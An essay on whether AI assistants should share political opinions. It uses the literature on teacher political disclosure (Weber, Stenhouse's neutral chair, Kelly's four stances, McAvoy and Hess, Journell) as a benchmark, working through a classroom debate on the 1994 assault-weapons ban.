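# Should AI Assistants Share Political Opinions? The Norms for Teachers as a Benchmark

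## What it means for a teacher or an AI assistant to share an opinion

In education, political disclosure means a teacher telling students their own view on a contested political question. Philosophers of education have argued about it since at least the 1970s, school authorities have made rules about it, and researchers have asked students how they feel about it. The same question now comes up for AI assistants, general-purpose conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them to explain political issues, and some then ask for an opinion.

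McAvoy (2017), in *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?*, describes how a teacher might be asked for a political opinion. A twelfth-grade government class spends two weeks on the Second Amendment to the US Constitution, which concerns the right to bear arms. The students read majority and dissenting Supreme Court opinions and compare arguments for and against gun restrictions. On the last day, they debate whether Congress should bring back the 1994 ban on making and selling assault rifles and high-capacity magazines, which lapsed in 2004. The class is evenly split, and the discussion stalls. A student asks the teacher, Mr Ford, "what do you think?" Mr Ford opposes the ban, but he hands the question back to the class.

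Suppose someone at home has been reading about the same law with an assistant's help. The assistant has summarised the court cases and given the main arguments on each side, and the user then types the same four words.

Teachers are a plausible benchmark for AI assistants because both can supply knowledge that the other person lacks, and people tend to trust them. Teachers and assistants also deal with the same person repeatedly, over a school year or months of daily use, and that person may ask directly for their opinion. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, starts from the premise that schoolteachers have great persuasive power over what pupils believe. Journell (2016), in *Making a Case for Teacher Political Disclosure*, writes that teachers' "natural authority" as experts can lead students to mistake an opinion for a fact. A medical student who took part in *Charged Topics in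 Medical Education* wanted to hear a respected mentor's opinion because it might affect the student's own thinking. However, a norm for teachers may not apply to assistants if it rests on the pupils' age, for example, or on the power to give grades, because assistants talk mostly to adults and do not grade them.

### Discussing, disclosing, advocating, imposing

A teacher or an AI assistant can discuss the rifle ban without having, or revealing, a view on it. Discussing it includes explaining what the 1994 law prohibited, what the courts have held, why people support or oppose a new ban, and where an argument on either side is weak. A speaker who discusses the ban this way but declines to give an opinion is *withholding* a view, which is different from refusing to discuss the topic.

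To *disclose* a view is to let the listener know it, as one view among several. McAvoy calls this "sharing", and defines it as a teacher making an opinion known in a way that conveys that other opinions are available. A teacher who said "I think I'm against bringing the ban back, though some of you have made me less sure" would be disclosing a view, and so would an assistant that said something similar.

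*Advocacy* begins when the speaker tries to persuade the listener. A teacher is advocating if, after answering the student, they rebut each argument for the ban and ask who has changed their mind. So is an assistant that keeps returning to the case against the ban after the user has moved on. Advocacy does not always breach professional norms. McAvoy and Diana Hess studied high-school students and their social studies teachers, and found that the teachers often urged students to register to vote as soon as the law allowed and argued that voting is a civic duty. The teachers felt justified in doing this, even though Americans are free not to vote and students could reasonably disagree about whether voting is a duty.

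McAvoy's example of *imposing* a view is an aside in an economics lecture. In October 2016 a teacher, Ms Wishner, remarks that all the economic indicators show improvement under President Obama, and that anyone who says otherwise "doesn't know what they're talking about". Much of this is defensible, since output had grown, unemployment had fallen and the economy had added 10 million jobs. But wages for the lowest-paid 40 percent of workers had been flat since the mid-1980s, and income inequality had kept rising, so whether the economy had "improved" depends on the measure and the starting point. Ms Wishner shows the class no data. McAvoy does not quite call the remark sharing, because nothing marks it as an opinion. She does not quite call it advocacy either, because Ms Wishner does not try to convince the students and expects them to accept the remark as true. Hess and McAvoy use the term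 "political seepage" for views that teachers express unintentionally like this, often in the form of facts. Ms Wishner probably believes that her remark is a fact.

An assistant could do the same in a summary of the 1994 law by writing that the ban "failed" without giving a measure or a source, even if nobody asked for its opinion. An assistant can therefore impose a view even if it declines every direct request for one.

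Small changes of wording can move a sentence from one of these acts to another. Tillson compares a teacher who says "Jesus is the son of God" with one who says "I believe that Jesus Christ is the son of God". The first statement is about the world and puts some onus on the pupils to take the teacher's word for it, while the second is mostly a report about the teacher. Tillson grants that both endorse the claim, but the report does so more weakly. "The ban should not come back" and "I'm against bringing it back" differ in the same way. But a teacher who says "personally, I think" throughout a lesson can still end up campaigning.

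McAvoy concedes that the line between sharing and advocating is blurry. In another of her examples, a teacher walks into school during the 2016 election with a Hillary Clinton button on her coat. The button could be an invitation to talk about politics or an attempt to win support, depending partly on which buttons, if any, her colleagues are wearing.

Some people use "disclosure" more loosely. On the podcast Ethics and Education, the philosopher Harry Brighouse defines it as letting students know your conclusion about a morally or politically charged question that the class is investigating. On the programme, this includes jokes and facial expressions, which Brighouse calls "leaking". McAvoy's narrower sense is more useful for comparing rules, since a school can ask a teacher to give or withhold an opinion but has much less control over facial expressions.

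### Facts, policies and candidates

Whether a statement shares a political view depends on the question it answers. McAvoy counts a person's ideology, party affiliation, and opinions on public policy and candidates as political views. A democracy leaves these choices to the individual. Matters of established fact are not on the list. A teacher who uses evidence to convince a student that the Holocaust happened is trying to change the student's mind, but is not sharing a political view. McAvoy describes this as correcting a factual misconception. An assistant that gives a user the same correction is not sharing a political view either.

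A policy question is about what a government should do, and the answer usually depends partly on facts. Whether to ban assault rifles, for example, depends partly on how many deaths a ban would prevent, which is a factual question even if it is hard to answer. It also depends on how much weight a constitutional right should have against those deaths, which can't be settled with statistics. A teacher or AI assistant who is asked "what do you think?" can therefore give a partial answer without disclosing a political opinion, by saying which empirical claims in the debate hold up.

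Choosing a candidate means weighing dozens of policies and the candidate's character, and sharing that choice aligns the speaker with a party. Some teachers are therefore more guarded about their vote than about their views on particular issues. Kelly and Minnes Brandes (2001), in *Shifting Out of “Neutral”*, interviewed 12 student teachers in British Columbia, all from a programme on teaching for social justice. One of them, Sue, planned to vote for the Canadian Alliance, a conservative party, in the coming federal election. She did not tell her class how she would vote, and the class had spent equal time on each of the five major parties. But she wanted her students to know that she felt "really strongly" about some issues, because a teacher who seems neutral about everything risks looking apathetic.

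The other important distinction is between open and settled questions. A question is open if reasonable, informed people can still disagree about it, and settled if they cannot. Both factual and policy questions can be open or settled. Ms Wishner's remark concerned an open factual question, whereas whether the Holocaust occurred is a settled one. Disagreement alone does not make a question open. Petrovic (2016), in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*, points out that if it did, a small number of deniers could turn the Holocaust into a controversy. The disagreement has to be reasonable, and philosophers of education disagree about how to judge whether it is.

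In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, the philosopher Michael Hand (2020) argues that some moral questions can be settled too. Hand holds that there is decisively good reason to keep promises and not to cheat, while the arguments about eating meat are inconclusive. Hand also considers the arguments about voting in democratic elections inconclusive, yet the teachers in Hess and McAvoy's study were urging their students towards one side of that question.

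A settled question can still be worth discussing. Mathematicians have no doubts about an established proof, but pupils can learn a great deal by working towards it themselves. According to Hand, inquiry is worthwhile because the answer is difficult to reach and the pupils do not yet have it.

### Directive and non-directive teaching

Hand also distinguishes directive from non-directive teaching by what the teacher is trying to achieve. Directive teaching aims to get students to accept a particular answer, while non-directive teaching presents rival answers without steering students toward one. A lesson meant to show pupils why cheating is wrong is directive, and Mr Ford's two weeks on guns are non-directive. Non-directive teaching still has goals. In Tillson's example, a teacher covering a political theory may try to get students to understand it and care whether it is true, without trying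 to make them believe or disbelieve it.

Disclosing an opinion is different from teaching directively, and a teacher can do either without the other. Hand told the education magazine Tes, in *Some topics are not open to debate*, that when he sees room for rational disagreement, he can still commit firmly to an answer but should not try to make sure that his students reach the same one. A teacher who follows that advice can state a view and still teach non-directively. A teacher can also lead a class to a chosen conclusion through well-placed prompts and questions, without ever stating a view. An assistant could get a similar effect by choosing which arguments to put first and which to rebut.

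Tillson objects to defining the terms by intention, as Hand does, because two teachers could then behave identically in class while only one of them taught directively. Tillson would rather look for observable signs, such as whether the teacher marks a contrary answer wrong in an exam. This seems right, and it matters more for an assistant, since it is unclear what would count as its intention or how a user, who has the text of the conversation to go on, would find out. Warnick and Smith, also philosophers of education, have proposed a further category, "soft-directive" teaching. According to Tillson, Hand replies that a teacher either intends to impart a belief or does not, so there is no category in between.

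### Kelly's four stances

The most familiar map of the options comes from Thomas Kelly, an American education scholar. Kelly (1986), in *Discussing Controversial Issues*, distinguished four stances that a teacher might take, and later writers on disclosure still use the labels:

- *Exclusive neutrality*: the teacher keeps controversial issues out of the lesson and takes no side on them.
- *Exclusive partiality*: the teacher promotes one position and gives its rivals little or no hearing.
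- *Neutral impartiality*: the teacher opens the issue to discussion and sees that competing views get a fair hearing, while trying to stay silent about his or her own.
- *Committed impartiality*: the teacher states a view and also ensures that rival views get a full and fair hearing.

Thomas Kelly considered committed impartiality the most defensible stance, but he was writing about schools, and how defensible each stance is may depend on the setting. For example, in *The case against impartial university teaching*, Dhillon finds exclusive neutrality appropriate for schools but too limiting for universities.

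An assistant could respond to the question about rifles in any of these ways. It could refuse to talk about gun policy, or make only the case against a ban. It could lay out both cases and decline to choose between them. Or it could say which case it finds stronger and then give the best arguments for the other.

Distinguishing neutrality from impartiality makes the labels easier to follow. EdCan's *Impartiality Without Illusions*, a guide for Canadian school leaders, describes neutrality as "a personal stance" and impartiality as "a pedagogical discipline". Two teachers whom Journell studied during the 2008 US presidential election illustrate the difference. Both told their classes whom they supported, so neither was neutral. Mr Ryan, a conservative whose students mostly favoured Obama, took steps to give their opinions equal weight, and Journell places him close to committed impartiality.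 Mr Leander, an Obama supporter with a politically divided class, regularly called Republicans names ranging from "narrow-minded" to "evil", and Journell considers him a clear example of exclusive partiality.

Thomas Kelly's scheme has no obvious place for a teacher who conceals a view but still steers the class towards it. EdCan's list replaces Kelly's two "exclusive" stances with neutral partiality, which covers this teacher, and committed partiality. Both involve steering students to conclusions. A rule that forbids AI assistants only from stating opinions would permit neutral partiality.

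## The case for keeping opinions out of the classroom

The classic argument for withholding political opinions comes from *Science as a Vocation*, a public lecture that the German sociologist Max Weber gave to students in Munich, at their request, on 7 November 1917 (Tribe, 2018, *Max Weber's "Science as a Vocation"*). Weber agreed with the common opinion that politics has no place in the lecture room. He argued that students should not make an uproar around a professor whose politics they dislike, and that professors should not bring politics in either, least of all when it is their subject.

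Weber thought lecturers could teach political topics without taking sides. A lecturer on democracy should describe its forms, explain how each one works and affects people's lives, and compare them with undemocratic systems, so that students can take a stand according to their own ideals. Speakers at a political meeting have a duty to take sides, and they use words to win votes, but Weber thought it an outrage to use words that way in a lecture. He also saw that a lecturer can try to win students over without stating an opinion, and he thought the most unfair way to do this was "to let the facts speak for themselves."

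Weber's main practical reason is that students can't answer back. They have to attend for the sake of their careers and sit in silence, and nobody else is there to criticise the lecturer. Weber calls it irresponsible to exploit this situation. He says prophets and demagogues should go out into the streets and "speak where criticism is possible".

Weber's argument depends on the students' silence. He had no objection to professors who fought for their politics in the press, at meetings or in the market place, where the same students might hear the same opinions. In the market place, students can heckle, argue or walk away. If a lecturer takes questions, or teaches through discussion as Mr Ford did, students can argue in class too, and the objection is much weaker. A user of an AI assistant can also object at once. The objection still partly applies in a classroom, because students who are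 free to speak may keep quiet in front of the person who marks their exams.

Weber had a deeper argument that would apply even to a class where students spoke freely. He argued that people's ultimate values conflict and that scholarship can't settle which of them to serve. A scholar can say what means an end requires, what side effects to expect, and which wider outlook a position fits with. On the rifle ban, a scholar could describe the likely effects and what enforcement would involve, but not establish how to weigh them against a constitutional right. This argument shows that lecturers should not present their politics as a finding of their discipline, but not that they must hide them, since a lecturer could say "this is my preference, and my research doesn't establish it". Weber would still have objected to a lecturer saying that from the platform, where nobody could reply.

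### Stenhouse's neutral chair

Fifty years later, the British educationist Lawrence Stenhouse wanted pupils to do most of the talking, and still asked teachers to hold back their opinions. From 1967 he directed the Humanities Curriculum Project, which the Schools Council, a national curriculum body, and the Nuffield Foundation set up for pupils aged 14 to 16. The project team produced packs of material on themes such as war, poverty, the family, and law and order. Elliott, in *A curriculum for the study of human affairs*, gives the five principles in the project's handbook. Elliott was a member of the team. In short, they are:

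1. Teachers should take up controversial issues with adolescents.
2. They should not use their authority to promote their own views.
3. Discussion, and not instruction, should be at the core of the inquiry.
4. The discussion should protect differences of opinion and not aim for consensus.
5. The teacher, as chair, is responsible for the quality of the learning.

In *Safari Profiles*, MacDonald (1975), who ran the project's evaluation, gives a stronger version of the second principle, in which teachers accept a "criterion of neutrality at this stage of education". Both versions are about *promoting* a view, and MacDonald's applies only to one stage of schooling.

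Stenhouse's colleague Rudduck (1988), in *Changing the World of the Classroom by Understanding It*, argues that the teacher, as chair, should stay out of the argument because the authority of the traditional role might give the teacher's views "undue weight". Other teachers and the pupils' parents may also disagree with those views. Stenhouse meant neutrality as a procedure for getting pupils to reach their own understanding and take responsibility for it.

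A group of no more than about 15 pupils sits in a circle, and the chair gives them a piece of evidence, such as a poem, a photograph, a recording or an extract from a history book. The pupils discuss it without doing a comprehension exercise first, because the team believed pupils would come to understand the material by discussing it. The chair asks what a passage means and whether anyone reads it differently, stops interruptions, sums up, and waits through silences. If the discussion starts repeating itself, the chair introduces new evidence. An inquiry into one issue can last for weeks.

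Protecting minority opinion takes some skill, and the team wrote a list of questions for teachers to ask themselves while listening to tapes of their lessons. Teachers were to consider whether they always encouraged minority opinions, and to compare the effect of "Do we all agree?" with that of "What do other people think?" The list also covered subtler ways of taking sides, such as saying "that's interesting" to some pupils, or choosing evidence to push the group towards the teacher's own view. As chairs, teachers had to make sure the group examined every view critically, including those the teachers sympathised with, but they did not have to invent disagreement. Elliott recalls that the team often had to explain that protecting divergence of opinion was different from promoting it.

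The team tried all this in 36 schools in England and Wales between 1968 and 1970, and many teachers found it hard. In one school the pupils sat in silence, and the teachers suspected that the readings were too difficult. Elliott interviewed the pupils and found that they disagreed with the readings but thought the teacher would not like them to say so. They assumed that he agreed with the readings because he had handed them out. In other classes the pupils argued heatedly, but each of them held to their own position.

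MacDonald's case studies found that schools were much more authoritarian than they realised, and that results ranged from "dismal failure to spectacular success". Tests suggested that the pupils of trained teachers gained in language skills and self-esteem, although MacDonald describes the testing as seriously flawed. Elliott adds that several teachers came closer to chairing neutrally when they had time and support to analyse their own lessons. So at least some teachers could learn to do it, though not easily.

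Neutrality was most controversial over race, where people feared a neutral chair would let bigotry go unchallenged. The team ran a cautious experiment in six schools to test an earlier conclusion that teaching about race increases prejudice. MacDonald reports that the results did not confirm that conclusion, and a review of *The Work of Lawrence Stenhouse* says the process, if anything, encouraged tolerance. The Schools Council nevertheless blocked further work after consulting the Race Relations Board, which was hostile to the project.

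Elliott disagrees with Stenhouse's usual reading of the second principle. Elliott argues that a teacher could state a view and still be procedurally neutral if the teacher made it as open to challenge as any pupil's and then chaired impartially. This is close to what Thomas Kelly called committed impartiality. Elliott still thinks teachers should normally withhold their views, at least early on, because pupils find it so hard to separate a teacher's opinion from a teacher's authority. Recent guidance has kept the neutral chair but made it optional. Living Democracy's *Managing controversial issues in the classroom* lists the "impartial chairperson" as one of six roles for different situations.

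### The weight of a teacher's opinion

Weber and Stenhouse drew on several reasons for restraint, and these do not all support the same rule. Stenhouse's worry about authority can be written as an argument:

1. Students give a teacher's opinion more weight than the teacher's reasons deserve.
2. On an open question, being a teacher does not make someone's answer any better.
3. Teachers should not lead students to form political opinions on such a poor basis.
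4. So teachers should withhold their opinions on open questions.

The first premise is an empirical claim that many teachers believe. About half of the 35 teachers Hess and McAvoy surveyed worried that sharing a view would influence students. But the effect probably varies with what the students already know. McAvoy finds it hard to believe that Mr Ford's students, who had spent two weeks on the Second Amendment, would simply adopt his opinion. A student who knows little about politics might simply adopt a teacher's opinion.

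The second premise is too strong for questions that are partly factual. A teacher who has read the research on the 1994 ban may be better able than the students to judge whether it reduced deaths, and students would be right to give that judgement some extra weight. But they have no such reason to defer to the teacher on how to balance lives against rights.

Where the premises hold, they rule out disclosing an opinion as well as advocating it, because the teacher's position gives the opinion extra weight even when the teacher doesn't argue for it. Adding "but that's only my opinion" may help, but it may not be enough for a 14-year-old.

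### Grades

Weber's remark about careers suggests a different argument:

1. Teachers grade their students, and the grades matter to them.
2. Students who know a teacher's opinion may expect better grades for agreeing with it.
3. Some of them will then say and write things that they don't believe.
4. Students should be able to express their own political opinions in class.
5. So teachers should withhold theirs.

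This argument is about what students say, whereas the previous one is about what they come to believe. A student could find the teacher's case against the rifle ban completely unconvincing and still write an essay against the ban. This can happen even if the teacher marks fairly, as long as students suspect otherwise. Elliott's silent pupils held back because of a view they had only guessed at.

The argument applies to disclosure too, since students can start worrying about a teacher's opinion as soon as they know it. But it has little force if somebody else marks the work anonymously, if the discussion is ungraded and students trust that it is, or if the teacher gives an opinion after handing out final grades. A school could therefore deal with much of the problem by changing how it assesses students, without asking teachers to withhold their opinions all year.

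### The student's autonomy

Stenhouse's deepest commitment was to people's judging for themselves, and he thought that it diminished them when authority overruled their judgement. McAvoy describes autonomy as the disposition and capacity to revise one's commitments and make reasoned decisions about how to live. Shari Conditt, a government teacher in Washington State, told The Hechinger Report that she is "more focused on question-asking than I am on answer-giving". The argument behind this approach is:

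1. Schools should help students learn to reach political opinions by weighing evidence and reasons.
2. Students learn this by doing it.
3. A teacher who supplies an answer makes it easy for them to stop.
4. So teachers should withhold their answers.

This is a strong argument against imposing a view, as Ms Wishner did in her aside about the economy. It is weaker against disclosure, because the third premise is often false. McAvoy imagines Mr Ford saying that he is inclined to oppose the rifle ban but struggles with a poll showing that 54 percent of Americans support one. Mr Ford then asks the students who agree with him whether lawmakers should listen to the majority. His answer reveals his opinion and also gives the students a harder problem to think about.

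If Mr Ford had announced his opinion on the first morning, some students might have spent two weeks collecting reasons for or against it. The autonomy argument therefore gives teachers good reason to wait, but it doesn't show that they should never answer.

### A school that everyone has to attend

The last argument concerns the school as an institution:

1. The state requires children to go to school, and the public pays for it.
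2. Nobody should use such an institution to win support for one side of an open political question.
3. A teacher in class acts partly on behalf of the institution.
4. So teachers should not use their lessons to promote a side.

McAvoy compares schools with courts, the tax authority and the armed forces, which all have to serve the public without partisan bias. Schools also have a captive audience of children. But they can't be neutral about everything, because they have to prepare those children for democracy. The political philosopher Amy Gutmann tries to reconcile the two demands with a principle of *nonrepression*.

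Gutmann starts from the idea that citizens should together shape the future of their society, which she calls "conscious social reproduction". Today's majority may decide what schools teach, but it must leave the next generation able to make its own decisions. *Democracy & Democratic Education* (Gutmann, 1993) therefore defines nonrepression as a principle that forbids the state, and any group within it, from using education to unnecessarily restrict rational deliberation about different ways of living and organising society. The principle also requires schools to develop students' capacity to deliberate, including the truthfulness, nonviolence, toleration and mutual respect that deliberation depends on. Gutmann says that this is not neutral between conceptions of the good life. On McAvoy's reading, it allows schools to teach against racism and sexism.

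Nonrepression rules out some advocacy, such as a lesson that hides or ridicules the other side, but not disclosure as such. A teacher who says "I'm against the ban" and then gives the opposing case a full hearing has not restricted anybody's deliberation. What colleagues do also matters. McAvoy points out that if every teacher wore the same Clinton button, the school itself would seem to have taken a side. Forbidding all discussion of guns at a school would also be hard to reconcile with the principle, even if no teacher there ever expressed an opinion.

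The comparison with courts supports a stricter rule for opinions on parties and candidates than for opinions on policy. A judge who announced from the bench which party he voted for would damage trust in the court, even if he persuaded nobody. If public schools have the same duty to be nonpartisan, their teachers have a reason not to tell a class how they will vote. That reason is harder to extend to every policy question.

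### Whether silence favours the status quo

Some critics reject neutrality as an aim because they think silence is itself a political stance. Alyssa Dunn, an education professor, told The Hechinger Report that education is political to begin with, since somebody has to choose the textbooks and decide how to fund the schools. Kelly and Minnes Brandes think student teachers are wrong to believe they can stay "above the fray" as referees. A related complaint is that a teacher who takes no side helps keep existing arrangements in place, since they continue without anyone arguing for them. Critics on the left attacked Stenhouse's project as "bourgeois indoctrination", and according to MacDonald, activists complained that it replaced social action with a parlour game.

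Weber had already answered the claim that neutrality is impossible. He argued that lecturers should try to keep their sympathies out of a lecture even though they will sometimes fail, just as they should try to get the facts right even though they sometimes make mistakes.

A teacher who skips a political issue protects existing arrangements, but one who only withholds an opinion can still say a great deal about the issue. Weber thought a teacher's first task was to make students face "inconvenient" facts, meaning facts that are awkward for their own party's opinions, and he thought there were such facts for his own opinions too. Pupils who spend several weeks on poverty with a teacher who chairs the discussion and keeps bringing in new evidence and minority views will probably examine existing arrangements more closely than most adults do.

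Disclosure is also unlikely to help the dissenters. Teachers and experts told The Hechinger Report that teachers whose politics differ from their community's tend to be less willing to talk frankly about current events. If so, the teachers who chose to share their opinions when allowed would mostly be those who agreed with their neighbours, and pupils would hear the local majority's opinion again from a teacher. This seems to be the best reply to the objection.

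But the reply holds only if the teacher has picked the right questions to be neutral about. A teacher who treated racial equality as a matter with two respectable sides would be taking a political stance, however fairly they chaired the discussion. Elliott describes the project's issues as ones on which people in fact disagree and society accepts their right to do so. By that test, a shift in public opinion can open or close a question even if the arguments have not changed.

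## The case for disclosing opinions, and for leaving it to the teacher's judgement

A teacher who chairs discussions as Stenhouse recommended can show students how to question evidence and listen to people they disagree with. In the conference paper *The Neutral Teacher* (1975), the British philosopher Mary Warnock argued that students also need to see somebody reach a conclusion, and that a teacher who never draws one cannot show them how to do it.

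By the end of their two weeks on guns, Mr Ford's students had heard plenty of arguments, but they still had to decide how strong each one was and whether the arguments for the rifle ban outweighed those against it. People learn to weigh arguments partly by watching others do it. If teachers only ever say there are good points on both sides, students might come to think that educated people don't take sides, or that all answers are equally good.

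Warnock described the questions in the paper as mostly "empirical and practical rather than philosophical", and researchers could in principle test whether students reason better after watching a teacher decide. She believed in setting an example. When she was headmistress of Oxford High School, a post she held until 1972, the junior orchestra needed a French horn player, so she bought a horn and began learning it from scratch. Graham (2021), in *What Are Schools For?*, reports that she also thought children learn morality best by seeing their teachers behave well. Some teachers asked who they were to dictate morality to pupils, and she attributed their reticence to moral relativism. But she was thinking of values that she believed all humans share, and a teacher can set an example of honesty without discussing a political issue such as gun control.

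The American philosopher Israel Scheffler held a similar view, which Hare (2000) describes in *Reflections on the Teacher's Tasks*. Scheffler thought that teachers who try to get students to believe something should offer only reasons that they accept themselves, and should let students challenge those reasons. This means revealing their own judgements and risking having students find fault with them. His argument doesn't quite apply to Mr Ford, who wasn't trying to get his students to believe anything about the ban. But Hare adds that any teacher who has given an opinion, as Mr Ford did, can change it when a student raises a good objection. He considers this a particularly telling lesson in open-mindedness, because admitting a mistake takes courage. Hare still sees a use for neutrality, especially early in a discussion, while the class is exploring the alternatives.

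These are good reasons for teachers to reach some conclusions in front of their students, but teachers could do that on questions that no longer divide people. A history teacher could explain why she thinks the United States was right to repeal Prohibition, and students would see how somebody weighs personal freedom against public health. So Warnock's argument doesn't show that teachers should give their opinions on current political issues. Students couldn't learn from the Prohibition lesson, however, how to state an opinion to people who might be angry about it.

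### Committed impartiality

*Social Studies Teachers' Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion* (Miller-Lane, Denton and May, 2006) reports Thomas Kelly's argument that teachers have a responsibility to state their positions when they discuss controversial issues with a class. In EdCan's account, Kelly answers that people who worry this would bias lessons are confusing neutrality with impartiality, since a teacher who states her beliefs can still run a balanced discussion.

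This shows that disclosure can be fair, but not that teachers have a duty to disclose. Honesty doesn't create that duty. It only forbids teachers to pretend that they are undecided, which is a much weaker requirement than Kelly's. Mr Ford wasn't being dishonest when he declined to answer, though he would have been if he had claimed to have no opinion. Honesty can still lead a teacher to disclose, as it did for a political science teacher who commented on Harry Brighouse's blog post *Political Disclosure in the College Classroom* (2025). The teacher had moved from withholding opinions to disclosing them, mainly because honesty seemed important for building trust with students.

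Stating a view is the easy part of committed impartiality. The teacher also has to make the best case for rival views, including those that nobody in the room holds. Students have to be free to attack the teacher's reasons, and the teacher has to answer with better reasons or concede the point. A student who argues well against the teacher should get the same grade as one who argues equally well on the teacher's side, and should be able to count on that beforehand.

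Tony Laden, a philosopher at the University of Illinois at Chicago who sometimes discloses his views, described on Ethics and Education how he tries to do this. If he catches himself building an argument for one side, he jumps to an opposing view before the discussion moves on. He used to think it was enough to tell students repeatedly that the class had no party line and that grades depended on the quality of their arguments. Now, in the first week, he hands out a list of views and affiliations that people in the class might have. When the class discusses punishment, students know that some classmates may have been in prison and others may work as parole officers.

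One sign that a teacher has succeeded is that students who have heard the teacher's opinion can't detect it in the teaching. Alan White, another commenter on Brighouse's post, taught philosophy of religion and told students at the start of each course that he was not religious. Course evaluations showed that some of them came to think he had lied.

Miller-Lane, Denton and May asked twelve social studies teachers in a rural county in the northeastern United States what they thought of Kelly's proposal. The teachers generally rejected it and preferred to be impartial facilitators. One of their two main reasons was that they saw no guarantee of a tolerant environment. This is a serious problem for a duty to disclose, which would be hardest on teachers whose opinions are unpopular locally. After the 2016 election, Alyssa Dunn and two colleagues surveyed 730 teachers in 43 states. NEA Today, the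 magazine of a large American teachers' union, reports that the teachers who had the most difficulty were "ideological outsiders", meaning Clinton voters in areas that mostly supported Trump and Trump voters in areas that mostly supported Clinton. Their students would probably gain the most from hearing a teacher disagree with the majority, but it seems unreasonable to require those teachers to risk their jobs. It is easier to argue that schools should permit committed impartiality than that every teacher must practise it.

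### Letting students allow for a bias

Journell defends disclosure in a different way, arguing that students who know their teacher's politics can recognise an opinion as an opinion. Four of the teachers Journell observed during the 2008 election refused to say whom they supported, but all four said or did things that pointed to an answer. One regularly played Obama's speeches without giving a Republican perspective. If such slips are hard to prevent, students might be better off knowing where their teacher stands. Journell compares students to viewers of Fox News or MSNBC, who treat a channel's coverage sceptically if they know its reputation but may otherwise accept everything they hear.

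Journell tested part of this in 2012 with a civics teacher who tried to appear neutral but had said privately that he was voting for Obama. After the election, Journell asked the 26 students in an honours class how they thought the teacher had voted and why. Eleven said Obama and could point to things he had said in class. Eight more said Obama but couldn't explain why or relied on facts such as his being middle-class. Four said Romney and three had no idea. Yet Journell had heard the teacher show a preference for Obama's policies throughout the semester.

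So more than half of the class could not trace the teacher's politics to what he said. Journell infers that students like these may mistake a teacher's opinions for facts. They may, but the survey doesn't show it, because a student who couldn't guess the teacher's vote might have ignored or forgotten his political remarks. To find out, Journell would have had to ask the students whether they believed particular things the teacher had said.

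A more basic objection is that students need political knowledge to allow for a teacher's bias. Suppose Ms Wishner had told her economics class that she was a Democrat. To correct for the bias in her remark about the economy under Obama, a student would have to realise that Democrats and Republicans judged his record differently, and have some idea of which figures she had left out. A student who follows the news might manage this, but would probably have noticed the bias anyway. The student Journell most wants to help might not connect the remark with her party at all. McAvoy raises the opposite possibility, that students who know little about politics will assume a teacher's politics are correct because she is a teacher, in which case disclosure would make things worse.

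The best reply is that teachers can supply the missing knowledge. When Obama's record comes up, Ms Wishner could say, "I think Obama's record is good, but someone who cares most about wages at the bottom would point out that they have hardly moved." Students need very little political knowledge to use that, whereas if she only announces her party in September, they have to work out the consequences themselves. But the second half of her sentence helps them most, and she could say it without giving her own opinion. The transparency argument is therefore strongest for teachers who can't stop their opinions from slipping out, and weak for those who can reliably present both sides.

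Students can also overcorrect for a teacher's bias. One of the more conservative students of Mr Leander, the teacher who called Republicans names, told Journell that the lessons had made him "more of a Republican" because the bias was so obvious. Journell mentions this as evidence that open partisanship doesn't indoctrinate, but it's also an example of a teacher's politics influencing a student's, in this case by moving him further from the teacher's views.

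Journell's other main argument is that disclosure can teach tolerance. Students see a lot of political argument on television and online, and little of it is respectful. A teacher who practises committed impartiality can show them how to hold a strong opinion and still treat opponents well. Students who share the opinion see someone on their own side being fair to the other, and those who don't share it get practice in disagreeing with somebody in authority. Unlike the lesson about Prohibition, this one requires a current issue, because it's easy to be respectful about a dispute that was settled decades ago.

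But teachers can also set a bad example. In May 2012 a North Carolina teacher, Tonya Dixon-Neely, got into a shouting match with students who had asked whether Obama had ever bullied anyone, and a recording spread across the country. Journell concedes that the line between committed impartiality and exclusive partiality is thin, and that the same teacher can cross it on one issue and not on another. But he replies that classroom discipline can also go badly wrong, and few people would want teachers to give it up. The comparison isn't very convincing, because a school can't run without discipline, while many good teachers never disclose their politics. It does show that Dixon-Neely's case is a poor argument for banning disclosure by other teachers.

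### Professional judgement

In their book *The Political Classroom*, Diana Hess and McAvoy reject the idea that disclosure is always right or always wrong. Some professions do have fixed rules of this kind. Lawyers must respect their clients' confidences, and engineers who take bribes can lose their licences. But a lawyer usually deals with one client at a time, whereas a high-school teacher faces between 20 and 40 students whose needs may conflict. Hess and McAvoy therefore want teachers to decide case by case, using three kinds of consideration:

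- *Context*, including the students' ages, the political make-up of the class, and whether the school is public or private.
- *Evidence* from research on what disclosure does in classrooms.
- *Aims*, such as helping students to think for themselves or keeping a discussion going.

McAvoy had to make a decision like this in August 2015, at the start of a workshop for about 50 Chicago high-school teachers. One blurted out, "What are we supposed to do with Trump?!", and the others laughed. Joining in might have made any Republicans in the room feel unwelcome, but brushing the question aside would have dismissed a real worry. Donald Trump had said he intended to deport 11 million immigrants, and Chicago has a large Latino population. Latino students might think that a teacher who stayed impartial didn't care what happened to them, while students who supported Trump might stop talking if the teacher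 took a stand. McAvoy said it was a hard question and that the workshop would come back to it.

In *The Controversy Over Controversies*, Warnick and Smith also argue for flexibility, because they think learning to be rational has many dimensions. A lesson could be good for one dimension and bad for another. For example, watching a teacher defend an opinion may help students learn to argue but leave them less practice in making up their own minds.

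### The campaign button

McAvoy develops the case of the Clinton button to show how much can depend on context. The teacher, Ms Vakil, may stop to chat with colleagues and students on her way through the school. When she gets to her room, she hangs her jacket in a closet, so she never teaches with the button on.

Students who support Trump may still see it in the corridor and feel less welcome in her class. But she is also a citizen with political rights, and forbidding teachers to park a car with a political bumper sticker at school seems wrong. Students may also benefit from seeing an adult take part in politics. McAvoy notes that a teacher's freedom to speak narrows somewhere between home and the first lesson. Teachers can swear at people in public but not at their students, and they can seek converts on social media but not in school hallways. But they are also mentors, and students would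 lose something if teachers never showed anything of themselves.

Now suppose that Ms Vakil's colleagues wear buttons for various candidates, and that students can discuss the election freely. Her button then expresses her own opinion, and students will see several others on the way to class. But if every teacher at a school wears a Clinton button, students who don't support Clinton have reason to think that their views are out of place there, even though Ms Vakil has done the same thing in both schools.

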